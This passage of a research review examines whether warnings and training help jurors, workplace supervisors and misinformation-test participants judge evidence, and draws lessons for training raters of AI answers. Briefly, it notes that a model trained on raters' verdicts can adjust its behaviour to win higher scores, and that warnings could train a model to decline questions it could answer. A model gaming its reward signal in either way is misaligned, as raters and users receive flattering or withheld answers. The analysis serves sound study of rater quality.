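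In an experiment by Edith Greene that Papailiou and colleagues describe, this instruction cut the conviction rate on the stronger evidence from 41% to 7%. The rate on the weaker evidence stayed at 3%, which was already too low to fall much. Mock jurors had been able to tell the two cases apart, but with the instruction they acquitted nearly everyone.

Leverick objects that they were right to. The case was about a bottle thrown in a bar, and nobody had seen the defendant throw it. Even in the stronger version, the only evidence against him was an employee's testimony that he "might have done so". Acquittal is a reasonable verdict on such evidence, so the experiment had no case in which distrust was clearly a mistake.

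Greene's second experiment used the same evidence, but the jurors were 139 people a court had summoned for jury service but not selected. Greene rewrote the instruction in plainer language and made it consistent with research on memory. The new instruction raised acquittals from 42% to 73% on the weaker evidence and from 22% to 75% on the stronger. People who heard it also knew more about what makes eyewitnesses unreliable, but they did not apply that knowledge selectively. With only about 23 people in each group, the failure to distinguish weaker from stronger evidence could be due to chance.

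Leverick reviewed five studies of such instructions, all of which predate the research on New Jersey's version, and considers them too flawed to justify the common view that instructions don't work. That is a fair criticism of the older research. But later tests of the New Jersey instruction haven't been more encouraging:

| Test of the New Jersey instruction | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
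| Papailiou and colleagues | 335 people | Fewer convictions on weak and strong evidence alike |
| Dillon and colleagues | 468 people | Overall scepticism about the identification, which didn't carry over into verdicts |
| Jones, Bergold and colleagues | 452 people | No effect on verdicts |
| Bergold and colleagues | 79 juries | No effect on verdicts |

Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, confirmed the general distrust, but it affected people's opinions of the witness more than their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, found that jurors could distinguish good police procedures from bad ones without help. Testimony from an expert on memory didn't make them better at this, and it made them less likely to convict whatever the quality of the evidence. Bergold, Jones and colleagues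 (2021), in *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, found that the instruction had no effect on juries of five to nine people, although deliberating before the verdict might have helped them use it.

These experiments varied the quality of the evidence, not whether the witness was right, and a witness can be right despite a badly run lineup. Skalon and Beaudry (2020), in *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence*, came closer to the rater's task by showing 232 people recordings of genuine eyewitnesses, some of whom had identified the right person and some the wrong one. When the police procedure was neutral, people believed the accurate witnesses more often. An instruction used in Victoria, Australia, didn't make them better at this. When the procedure was suggestive, the instruction made them more willing to believe the witness, the opposite of its intended effect.

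### Lessons that worked

Pawlenko and colleagues obtained a very different result with a set of 24 slides. Before reading a murder trial transcript, 293 psychology students saw one of three presentations. One covered a juror's general duties. Another explained five factors that the US Supreme Court had told jurors to consider, including the witness's confidence at the lineup. The third was a teaching aid called I-I-Eye, named for the interview, the identification and the eyewitness factors. It taught students to examine the police interview first, then the lineup, and finally the conditions at the crime scene, and gave examples of good and bad practice.

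With the aid, 55% convicted on the strong evidence and 16% on the weak. In the two comparison groups, around 30% convicted whether the evidence was strong or weak.

In *Evaluating witness testimony*, Helm (2021) tested a shorter lesson on 411 British adults, who read a summary of a case based on a real wrongful conviction. In the weak version of the case, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first witness. Some participants first read a basic direction from the judge, which warned that convincing witnesses can be wrong and can mistake someone they have seen or heard about elsewhere for the culprit. Others read a training direction, which explained how such mistakes happen and described experiments that had produced them.

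The basic direction had no significant effect on verdicts. The training direction cut convictions from 41% to 24% when the evidence was weak and left them almost unchanged when it was strong.

| Experiment and instruction | Convicted on strong evidence | Convicted on weak evidence | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues: short instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Papailiou and colleagues: New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |
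| Pawlenko and colleagues: juror's duties | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues: Supreme Court's factors | 27% | 36% | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues: I-I-Eye | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| Helm: no direction | 72% | 41% | 0.81 | −0.18 |
| Helm: training direction | 73% | 24% | 1.34 | 0.05 |

I-I-Eye greatly improved discrimination and hardly changed the criterion. It also made students more willing to believe a good witness, which a warning alone would not be expected to do. The reasons these students gave for their verdicts suggest they used what they learned. They were much more likely than the others to mention how the police had conducted the interview and the lineup. By contrast, people given Guo and colleagues' lesson on persuasion rarely mentioned the strategies it taught.

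The test favoured the aid, because the two transcripts differed in 11 respects, all concerning the interview or the lineup, which the slides had told students to examine first. Helm's test similarly favoured the training direction, which explained the same kind of mistake that the weak case contained. Helm's result is also less certain, because the test of whether the direction affected judgments of weak evidence more than judgments of strong evidence narrowly missed significance (p = .096).

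Two follow-up experiments on I-I-Eye, each with more than 300 people, had weaker results. Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision-making*, found that it helped people recognise strong cases but did little when the evidence was weak. The benefit for strong cases is the less useful half of the original result for a developer worried about persuasive wrong answers. Adding an exercise to make the lesson active did not improve results further, although inoculation researchers expect active preparation to work better.

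New Jersey's instruction can also be improved. Berman (2015), in *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions*, found that the original was less effective than intended. In a second study, mock jurors were most sensitive to the quality of an identification when the judge covered all the factors, not only the relevant ones, and they evaluated the evidence before giving a verdict. Jones (2015), in *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification*, shortened the instruction and added prompts from I-I-Eye about how each factor affects accuracy. This made jurors more sensitive to how good a view the witness had, whether they evaluated the evidence before or after the verdict. Jones and Penrod (2018), in *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, also report that a modified version worked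 better than no instruction, while the original had no effect. Steven Penrod supervised both dissertations and co-wrote the 2018 paper, so these results need confirmation from another group.

### What the successful lessons share

Papailiou and colleagues suspected that I-I-Eye worked because it seemed to come from the researchers. Jurors might take a judge's warning as a comment on the witness in the case, but they wouldn't take slides shown before the trial that way. Helm's result counts against this explanation, since the training direction came from a judge and didn't reduce convictions when the evidence was strong.

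Timing is a more plausible explanation. I-I-Eye and the training direction both came before the evidence. Helm argues that jurors build a story as they listen, so anything they learn afterwards has to compete with a story they already believe. But the basic direction also came first and didn't change verdicts, so an early warning is not enough.

Having raters evaluate the evidence before the verdict is attractive because it would be easy to require. They could answer a few questions about an answer's sources before scoring it. Berman's result supports this order, but Jones's suggests that it makes little difference once the instruction is clear.

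The most consistent common feature is help with applying the lesson. The New Jersey judge explains why many of the factors matter but leaves jurors to combine a dozen or more of them, most of which are reasons a witness might be wrong. I-I-Eye put the checks in order and contrasted good practice (an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect) with bad (an officer who does). Helm gave examples of the relevant mistake, and Jones gave jurors prompts that explained what each factor implied.

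A smaller experiment that Leverick describes fits this explanation. All 80 participants read about a dangerous driving case and learned that eyewitnesses can be unreliable. Half also learned that talking to another witness can alter a person's memory. This specific warning lowered belief in a witness who changed her account after such a conversation, but not in one whose account stayed the same.

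The equivalent for raters would be to show them a source that supports an answer next to one that doesn't, so that they know what both sound and misleading citations look like. Employers have also long used examples of good and bad work to teach supervisors common standards.

Papailiou and colleagues suggest letting judges omit the warning about lineups when the police have followed the rules. The judge would need to know only whether the procedure was sound, not whether the witness was right. A developer could similarly show a warning only beside answers with a fault that a program can detect, such as a citation to a source that doesn't exist. This wouldn't catch the answer about Finland, because its sources are genuine.

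### When distrust may be the right response

General distrust could still be an improvement if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Papailiou and colleagues cite the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer".

Suppose, for simplicity, that every defendant in their strong case is guilty and every defendant in their weak case is innocent. In 100 trials of each kind, the New Jersey instruction would save 14 innocent people from prison and let 14 guilty people go. Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is the worse error should welcome that. Even with nine guilty defendants for every innocent one, the instruction would free nine guilty people for each innocent person it saved, which is just within Blackstone's limit.

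But a court could get nearly the same benefit by randomly throwing out half of the guilty verdicts reached under the short instruction. Convictions would then fall to 13% on the strong evidence and about 12% on the weak. The argument that wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals is a good reason to want fewer convictions, but it doesn't show that the instruction improved anyone's judgment, and a court could also reduce convictions by requiring stronger proof. I-I-Eye can be defended without this argument, because students who saw it convicted more often on strong evidence and less often on weak evidence.

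How harmful it is to approve a wrong answer, relative to rejecting a correct one, depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. If approved answers go straight into a training set, the comparison with a court is fairly close. In the earlier illustration, a stricter rater removed 44 wrong answers from the set but also removed 144 correct ones. That is worthwhile if including a wrong answer does more harm than losing 3.3 correct ones, which may well be the case when the answers concern drug doses, for example.

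The comparison with jurors breaks down if raters' verdicts serve as rewards. An acquittal leaves the defendant as he was before the trial, but a rejected answer trains the model to give fewer answers like it. Suppose that raters behaved like Papailiou and colleagues' jurors and that each approval earned the model one point. Without the warning, a correct answer would earn 0.26 points on average and a wrong one 0.23. With the warning, they would earn 0.12 and 0.09. The difference is 0.03 either way, so the warning would not strengthen the incentive to be correct. If declining to answer earned a fixed 0.2 points, answering would earn more than declining without the warning but less with it, so the warning could train the model to decline even questions it could have answered correctly. When raters choose between two answers, distrusting both equally has no effect.

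Raters also start from a different position than jurors. Only about a quarter of the jurors in Papailiou and colleagues' study convicted, even with the short instruction, partly because the law tells jurors to acquit when in doubt. Raters who start out too lenient have more reason to become stricter than those jurors did.

A developer who wants stricter verdicts can ask for them without a warning. If approving a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one, a rater should approve an answer only when the chance that it is correct exceeds k/(k + 1). With Blackstone's ratio of ten, that threshold is about 91%. Telling raters to "approve an answer only if you are at least 91% sure it is correct" would let the developer decide how strict to be, instead of leaving each rater to guess how suspicious a warning is meant to make them. Raters would still approve any wrong answer persuasive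 enough to make them that sure.

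## Training workplace raters to avoid rating errors

Employers warned supervisors about rating errors long before training them with examples of good and bad work. A supervisor's scores can decide who gets a promotion or a raise. Psychologists have written since at least 1920 about the halo effect, in which a good impression of an employee in one respect raises all their other scores, so that someone charming also gets high marks for planning. Another common error is leniency, a tendency to score everybody too high.

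Rater error training warns raters about faults such as halo and leniency. According to Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, trainers in the 1940s defined these errors and simply told people to avoid them. By the 1970s, some companies ran workshops in which supervisors scored people on video and then discussed the errors in their own scores. Many of these programs worked by their own standard, in that trained supervisors gave lower scores and their scores for any one employee varied more from quality to quality.

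Researchers assumed the scores were therefore more accurate, but they rarely checked. Stamoulis counts only three published studies of error training before 1981 that measured accuracy or validity. Two were by the psychologist Walter Borman, who tested first a lecture and then a workshop, in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979). He found less halo both times but no clear gain in accuracy.

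The third study, by Bernardin and Pence (1980), had a worse result. Trained raters showed fewer of the usual errors than untrained ones but were less accurate. Bernardin and Pence gave their explanation in the paper's subtitle, "Creating new response sets and decreasing accuracy". A response set is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. The trained raters had learned to give lower scores and to vary each person's scores more, which they could do without observing anybody more closely. In a follow-up paper, Bernardin and Buckley (1981) added that the purpose of such training is obvious, so people may just be giving the trainer what the trainer seems to want.

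A supervisor who lowers every score is showing general distrust. Deliberately varying the scores can do more harm, because scoring employees differently without having seen a difference between them adds noise. Similarly, raters of AI answers who are warned that wrong answers often sound confident might try to follow the warning by marking down a confident answer now and then, without checking any of them.

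### Error training against accuracy training

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, compared error training with another training program. She had 108 students watch videos of managers talking to a problem employee and score each manager from 1 to 7 on five skills, such as resolving conflict. Actors played the managers from scripts. Fourteen experts studied the scripts and scored the performances, and Pulakos used their average scores as the true scores.

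Pulakos randomly divided the students into four groups of 27. One group had no training, and the other three trained for 90 minutes with two videos that did not appear in the test.

In the error training, the trainer introduced the first manager as very good and asked the students to score him. His true scores ranged from 3.31 to 6.08. Some students scored him high on everything because of the introduction, and the trainer told them they had committed the halo error. The trainer also warned against leniency, staying in the middle of the scale, and comparing each person with the previous one.

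In the accuracy training, which didn't mention errors, the trainer explained each skill and described what a manager would do at each level. The students then scored the same two videos and discussed which of the manager's actions justified which score. The last group had a condensed version of both programs.

The table shows how far the scores students gave were from the true scores on average, and how well the two correlated. Pulakos averaged the correlations on a transformed scale, and they are converted back here. Excess halo is how much more closely the students' scores for different skills moved together than the true scores did. Leniency is the average score students gave minus the average true score.

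| Training | Distance from true scores | Correlation with true scores | Excess halo | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Both, condensed | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Error training removed nearly all the excess halo but didn't bring scores significantly closer to the true scores. It also had no significant effect on leniency, although the trainer had warned about it. Accuracy training eliminated leniency even though it didn't cover it, presumably because raters who know what level of performance earns a 3 are less tempted to give that performance a 5.

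Error training did better on the correlations than on the distances. The correlations don't depend on how strict a student is overall, only on how well the student's scores for a skill follow the differences between managers, so they come closer to measuring discrimination. Error training raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.77, a significant gain. It improved the distance by about 0.47 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 1.0, which is consistent with no effect but doesn't rule out a benefit. Only the distances fit Pulakos's later statement that studies had found error training to have "virtually no effect" on accuracy. Error training may well be better than nothing, but accuracy training was much more effective in the same 90 minutes.

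Adding error training to accuracy training seems to have done harm, since the correlation was significantly lower with both programs than with accuracy training alone. Several students in the combined group said they had spread out their scores to avoid the errors, even though they would have preferred to score some managers more evenly. Bernardin and Pence described the same habit. But the combined group also had to learn twice as much material in the same time, and Pulakos couldn't tell which explanation was right.

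A more recent study suggests the combination isn't always harmful. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, trained 85 students and 42 employees. Those who took a program combining error training with three other kinds of training came closest to the experts' scores when rating how well people did their tasks. Groups that had error training also knew more about biases than the others, though this doesn't by itself show that they judged better.

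### Why fewer visible errors don't mean better ratings

Pulakos's result fits a wider pattern. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, combined ten studies with 1,096 participants to see whether people who showed more halo, more leniency or a narrower range of scores were also less accurate. The average correlation between the measures of error and the measures of accuracy was 0.05, so the error measures explained about a quarter of one percent of the differences in accuracy. Even at the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.11. Murphy and Balzer advise against using error measures as an indirect sign of accuracy.

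Pulakos cites an earlier estimate from four studies, in which halo and accuracy were modestly related. Surprisingly, people whose scores showed more halo tended to be slightly more accurate.

This makes sense if some of what looks like halo is accurate, because some people really are good, or bad, at most of their job. The trainer in Pulakos's error training told students that "people are not typically all good or all bad", then showed them a second manager whose true scores on the five skills ranged only from 1.50 to 2.79. A student who gave him a 2 on every skill would have been less than half a point off on average, but the scores would have looked like a clear case of halo.

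A developer could make the same mistake by monitoring raters for signs of bias, such as how often they choose the more confident of two answers. Suppose the more confident answer is correct in 70 of 100 pairs. Raters who always choose it will look biased but be right 70 times, while raters who flip a coin will look unbiased but be right only about 50 times. If a warning moved raters from the first pattern towards the second, the monitoring would show an improvement even though the labels got worse. The developer can only detect this by including pairs with known answers.

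### Frame-of-reference training

Bernardin and Buckley proposed a different kind of training in 1981, a four-step method they called frame-of-reference training. They thought that supervisors often rate inaccurately because each has a private idea of what good work looks like, and that a trainer should replace these ideas with a shared one. Pulakos's accuracy training was an early version of this method.

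The trainer first defines each dimension, or quality, that the supervisors will score. In Pulakos's experiment, one dimension was how well the manager helped the employee develop professionally.

Examples at each level come next. A manager at the top of the scale on that dimension offers specific, useful suggestions and commits to helping. A manager in the middle offers general suggestions but usually makes no commitment, and one at the bottom shows little or no interest.

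The supervisors then practise on a case with known scores, usually a video of someone who is good at some things and bad at others. They write down their scores before discussing the case.

Finally, the trainer gives feedback, explaining which score the person should have received on each dimension and what the person did to earn it.

The second step depends on examples that people can recognise. Accuracy training made Pulakos's students significantly more accurate on only three of the five skills. She suspected that the descriptions of the other two were too vague. One described a manager who discusses problems "in a warm and supportive manner", which two people can easily interpret differently. Telling AI raters to reward "well supported" answers would be similarly vague.

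Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, provide some evidence on whether this training only makes people stricter. They pooled four studies in which 471 students scored videos of two executives, one weak and one strong, on a scale from 1 to 5. All the students heard definitions of the dimensions, but only the 302 in the training group had examples, practice and feedback. The weak executive's average overall score was 2.67 from the trained students and 2.94 from the others. The strong executive's was 3.86 from the trained students and 3.93 from the others.

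Training therefore lowered the weak executive's score and left the strong one's almost unchanged, whereas general distrust would have lowered both. Trained students also agreed more with one another. Their scores for the two executives were about 2.2 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.5 for untrained students. Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that two videos is a very small sample, and that some other difference between the executives, such as their age or looks, could have affected the result.

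Two meta-analyses cover the wider research. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared the effects of error training, frame-of-reference training and two other kinds of training on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated that work with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The largest improvements were in a correlation with true scores, like the one in the table above, and in how accurately people reported the behaviour they had seen. Both results are encouraging because applying a stricter criterion would not by itself improve either measure.

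Rater training does not always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already agree on what makes a good knot, leaving the training little to add, but the sample may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

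Bernardin and Buckley had predicted that the training would mainly help people with unusual standards. Stamoulis tested this and found that the training improved accuracy, but no more for those people than for the rest. A developer therefore has no good reason yet to reserve the training for raters who disagree with their colleagues.

### Which parts of the training matter

An experiment in *Rater training* tried to separate the effects of the training steps, using a more demanding control group than earlier studies had. Repeated practice made people more accurate, and feedback on the practice made them more accurate still. Teaching people about dimensions and standards made them agree with one another more, but didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

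If this holds for AI raters, a developer who can run only part of the program should keep the practice and feedback. The result is also a reason not to judge a training program by how much raters agree afterwards, because raters who have learned the same wrong rule will agree closely.

The practice should also match the real task. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, had 144 students rate the same videos of managers using one of two forms. One form asked how good each manager was at each skill, and the other asked how many times the manager did particular things. One group of students was trained to judge levels of skill. A second group memorised a list of actions and practised counting them without judging them good or bad. A third group did an unrelated role-play.

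Students who had practised judging were the most accurate on the form about quality, followed by those who had practised counting. Only practice in counting helped on the form about frequency. Raters should therefore practise the task they will do, whether that is choosing between two AI answers or marking individual errors.

### A session for raters of AI answers

A developer could adapt the four steps for raters of AI answers. The trainer would define correctness and support from sources as separate dimensions, and explain that an answer's confidence, length and polish count toward neither.

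The examples for support might use three levels. At the top level, the source states the same claim about the same place, time and people. At the middle level, it supports only a narrower claim. At the bottom level, it contradicts the answer or doesn't mention the matter. The answer about Finland would get a middle mark for support and the lowest mark for correctness. The successful teaching aid for jurors differed from the judges' warnings by including similar examples of sound and unsound practice.

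The practice would consist of pairs of confident answers, one right and one wrong. For example, a user asks which country first issued postage stamps. One answer is Britain, in 1840, and the other is Brazil, in 1843. Both are fluent, express no doubt and cite two genuine sources. The raters choose one and write down their reason, and only then does the trainer give feedback:

> The first answer is correct. The second cites a real page, but that page calls Brazil the first country in the Americas to issue stamps. You could have found this by opening the source and reading the sentence containing the word "first".

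Some of the correct answers should sound unlikely. If a user asks whether Oxford University is older than the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, the right answer is a flat yes, by more than two centuries. A rater who has learned to doubt bold claims will reject that answer, then learn from the feedback that this habit makes them reject correct answers.

Because both answers in a pair are confident, a rater can't choose between them by rewarding or punishing confidence. This is the main advantage of these pairs over error training, and over the persuasion lesson given to people judging news, which named the strategies to look out for. To detect any dislike of confidence, the developer should add pairs in which only one answer sounds confident, and make that answer correct half the time.

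At three minutes per choice, 20 pairs would take an hour, plus time for the feedback. Experts would have to check which answers are right and make sure the wrong ones aren't also shorter, vaguer or worse formatted.

### Where the comparison with supervisors is weakest

The true scores in the workplace studies were experts' opinions on a scale. Students who didn't know what the experts meant by a 5 could become more accurate just by learning it. People rating AI answers already understand the claim that Britain issued the first stamps, but they don't know whether it is true, and learning a shared standard doesn't give them that knowledge. The training may therefore improve judgments about whether sources support an answer, where raters do have a standard to learn, more than judgments about whether the answer is true.

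The video also contained everything the students needed. But the evidence against a persuasive wrong answer is often in a source that raters in a hurry may not open, even after practising.

People who grade essays in large examinations are a closer match than supervisors because they also judge one text after another. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, studied 66 raters in a statewide writing test to compare two ways of delivering the training. He notes that researchers have studied training far less in such tests than in workplaces. But essay graders mostly judge how well a student writes, and good writing is what makes a persuasive wrong answer hard to reject.

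The managers in the videos were also following a script, so they didn't adjust their behaviour to win higher scores from the students watching, whereas a model trained on raters' verdicts can. Practice pairs from an earlier version of the model may teach raters to catch mistakes that the current version no longer makes, so the developer would have to find new pairs and pay experts to check them each time the model changes.

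## How long the effect of a warning lasts

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of warning them, but raters may work for months after a single training session. The most detailed evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from research on false news, much of it by a group that includes the developers of Bad News.

In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) had people play either Bad News or Tetris and rate the reliability of headlines. In the first experiment, 151 people repeated the ratings at regular intervals, and the effect of Bad News on trust in false headlines was still present three months later. In the second, with 194 people, the researchers left out the ratings in between. After two months the effect had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

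The repeated tests may have helped people remember the lesson. A third experiment found no sign that people had memorised their earlier answers or learned how to answer from the proportion of false headlines. But the first two experiments used different people and different true headlines, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

### Boosters after about ten days

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. The researchers tested a text, a game and a video against misinformation, and gave some participants a second dose, or booster, after about ten days.

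The text described the scientific consensus on climate change and warned about false petitions that dispute it. Participants later read such a petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). The booster repeated the same text.

The game was Bad News, and participants rated the reliability of misleading posts. The booster was a five-minute version of the game in which they practised three of the techniques again.

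The video took 30 seconds to explain how emotional language can manipulate people. Participants then rated how manipulative ten social media posts were. Each post had a neutral and an emotional version reporting the same news, and each participant saw one of the two, chosen at random. The last experiment compared three boosters: the same video again, a "threat" video that warned about manipulation without explaining it, and a "memory" video that explained it again without the warning.

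The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations.

| Lesson | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 (same video), 0.26 (threat), 0.44 (memory) |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less in the following three weeks. Forgetting usually follows a similar pattern, fast at first and then slower. Some researchers had instead expected inoculation to need a few days to take effect. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* lists similar declines in other research, including an effect that fell from 0.95 to 0.28 standard deviations within a week.

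The evidence for boosters is weaker than the paper's title implies. The text's effect at 29 days was 0.28 when people read it once and 0.48 when they read it twice, but the difference was not significant (p = .085). The game experiment ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it can't show whether the effect had disappeared or only shrunk. Showing the same video twice added almost nothing. The memory video worked best. Judging from the reported figures, its advantage over no booster was about three times its standard error, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

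Only the video experiment provides much evidence about discrimination. The text experiment measured belief in one true fact, which people could get right by remembering a number. The game experiment measured trust only in misleading posts, so lasting general distrust would have looked like success. The video experiment measured a difference in mean ratings, so equal suspicion of every post would not have improved a person's score, apart from the distortions that can affect any such difference. But participants were distinguishing emotional from neutral versions of the same news.

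### Forgetting the lesson or losing the motivation

The effect of a warning could fade because people forget what it taught them or because they stop caring. McGuire's theory emphasises that people who realise they are open to attack are motivated to defend themselves, and this motivation presumably wears off. If so, reminding people that they are vulnerable should restore the effect, whereas people who have forgotten the content need to hear it again.

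The threat and memory videos were meant to separate the two explanations. The memory video improved both discernment and scores on a quiz about the original lesson. The threat video improved neither. In the text and game experiments, boosters also improved people's memory of the lesson but not their motivation to resist misinformation. Across the five experiments, how much people remembered was the best predictor of how well they did.

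In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) report a related pattern. People usually accept a correction at first but later drift back towards the false belief. Those who forget the correction are more likely to drift back.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory mostly determines how long the effect lasts, and that motivation helps by making people remember more. That may be right, but their experiments are a poor test of whether motivation has a larger role. The threat video, which was meant to increase motivation, had no detectable effect on it (a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale), so the experiments don't show what would happen if people became more motivated.

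Better memory didn't reliably lead to better judgment. Watching the original video again improved quiz scores by 0.66 points, slightly more than the memory video did (0.54), yet it barely helped people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The booster game improved memory but had no significant effect on ratings. Memory and performance could also be correlated without one causing the other, because attentive people tend to do well on both kinds of test.

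For a developer, the two explanations suggest different remedies. Raters who have forgotten how to check a citation need to see an example again, while those who remember but no longer bother may need more time or a bonus for correct verdicts. Payment for accuracy did improve discrimination in the network meta-analysis of false-news research, and it doesn't depend on raters remembering a lesson. But that analysis had no useful follow-up data on payment, so it can't show whether the gain would last through weeks of rating.

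### How an early test slows forgetting

Researchers usually test people straight after a lesson, and this can change the results of later tests. In *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) had some people evaluate social media posts immediately after an inoculation video and again 48 hours later, while others were tested only at 48 hours. At 48 hours, those tested twice were 0.42 standard deviations better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. For those tested once, the difference was 0.01. A second experiment, with a game, had very similar results.

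The early test made people recall and apply the lesson, which strengthened their memory of it. Students use the same effect when they quiz themselves instead of rereading their notes. A researcher who tests people on the first day and again a month later is therefore measuring the combined effect of the lesson and the first test. The effect of the lesson alone may have lasted only a day or two.

For the video in the table, people who had no separate booster kept 78% of the original effect at 29 days, but all of them had taken a test straight after watching. Maertens and colleagues count that test as a booster. In their earlier video experiments without an immediate test, the effect stopped being statistically significant within two weeks.

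Raters who start work straight after the training can use the lesson on every answer they judge, which gives them an advantage over people who watch a video and go home. That is a reason to hold the training at the start of a shift rather than the end.

Practice strengthens whatever the rater took from the lesson, which may not be what the trainer meant. A rater who remembers "open the source and find the sentence" will get into the habit of checking sources, while one who remembers "confident answers are often wrong" will get into the habit of marking confident answers down. Since raters rarely learn which of their verdicts were correct, nothing in the work will stop the second habit.

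### Five months on Instagram and one week with a propaganda detector

Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) reported a much more durable effect in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. They showed Instagram users in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 34, a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, with the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. Between one and ten days later, they asked users in a one-question quiz whether another invented headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma.

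Among the 806 people who answered, 60% of those who had watched the video chose correctly, compared with 38% of those who hadn't, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%, so the difference hadn't shrunk.

The quiz measured only whether people could name a form of manipulation. It included no true headline and no option to say that the headline was fine. General distrust wouldn't have helped anyone pick the right label, so it can't explain the result. But the quiz also couldn't show whether the video had made people distrust honest news.

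The comparison between the groups is a larger problem. Instagram doesn't allow proper random assignment, so the researchers used birth months to decide who would see the video. They then invited only people who had watched at least half of it, about 12% of those it reached, to take the quiz. The control group had no such filter. People who watch half of an advert about manipulation may already be more interested in the subject and so do better on the quiz, and that advantage wouldn't fade in five months.

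The researchers acknowledge this self-selection. They add that about 1% of the people invited answered the quiz and that the later answers probably came from different people. They also suggest a more favourable explanation, that a single technique is easier to remember than the six in Bad News.

Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested a browser extension that highlights possible propaganda in news articles. Depending on the group, it also explained the technique or supplied background facts. About 300 people read one article with the tool and a second without it. About 100 others read only an overview of 14 propaganda techniques before the second article, and a control group read that article with no help.

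People scored higher on a questionnaire about critical thinking while they had the tool. Minutes later, on the second article, they scored no higher than anyone else, and a week later there was still no consistent difference. The benefit failed to carry over to the next article rather than fading over time.

People felt more aware of propaganda when they used the tool, but they weren't significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements, even while it was on. The experiment didn't test whether they could tell true claims from false ones. If a developer gives raters a program that highlights suspicious passages, any benefit will probably end when they stop using it.

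### Whether distrust or discrimination fades first

If a lesson makes raters both sharper and more suspicious, the sharpness should ideally last longer than the suspicion. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) had some people play Bad News and others play Tetris. Their supplement lists the average ratings of true and false headlines at every test, which allows a rough comparison of how long the two changes last. The table shows the change in the Bad News players' average ratings since before the game, minus the change in the Tetris players', on a seven-point scale.

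| Test | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, straight afterwards | −0.53 | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Experiment 1, three months later | −0.53 | −0.15 | +0.38 |
| Experiment 2, straight afterwards | −0.43 | −0.27 | +0.16 |
| Experiment 2, two months later | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.30 |

In both experiments, distrust of true headlines faded more than distrust of false ones, so the discernment gap was wider at the end than at the beginning. But each experiment had only three true headlines, and the researchers call the ratings of them unreliable. With no more than 60 people in each group at the end, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, the difference between the groups' trust in true headlines narrowed because the Tetris players lost some trust, rather than because the Bad News players regained theirs.

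The network meta-analysis *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* also reports better discrimination and a stricter criterion after three to four weeks. According to its supplement, d′ was higher by 0.15 after three weeks and 0.18 after four, and the criterion was higher by 0.11 and 0.17.

However, these figures seem to describe how people with no intervention changed over the month, rather than the effects of the interventions, because the table in the supplement compares them with the control group's scores on the immediate test. The control group may have seen easier headlines the second time, or its more careful members may have been more likely to come back.

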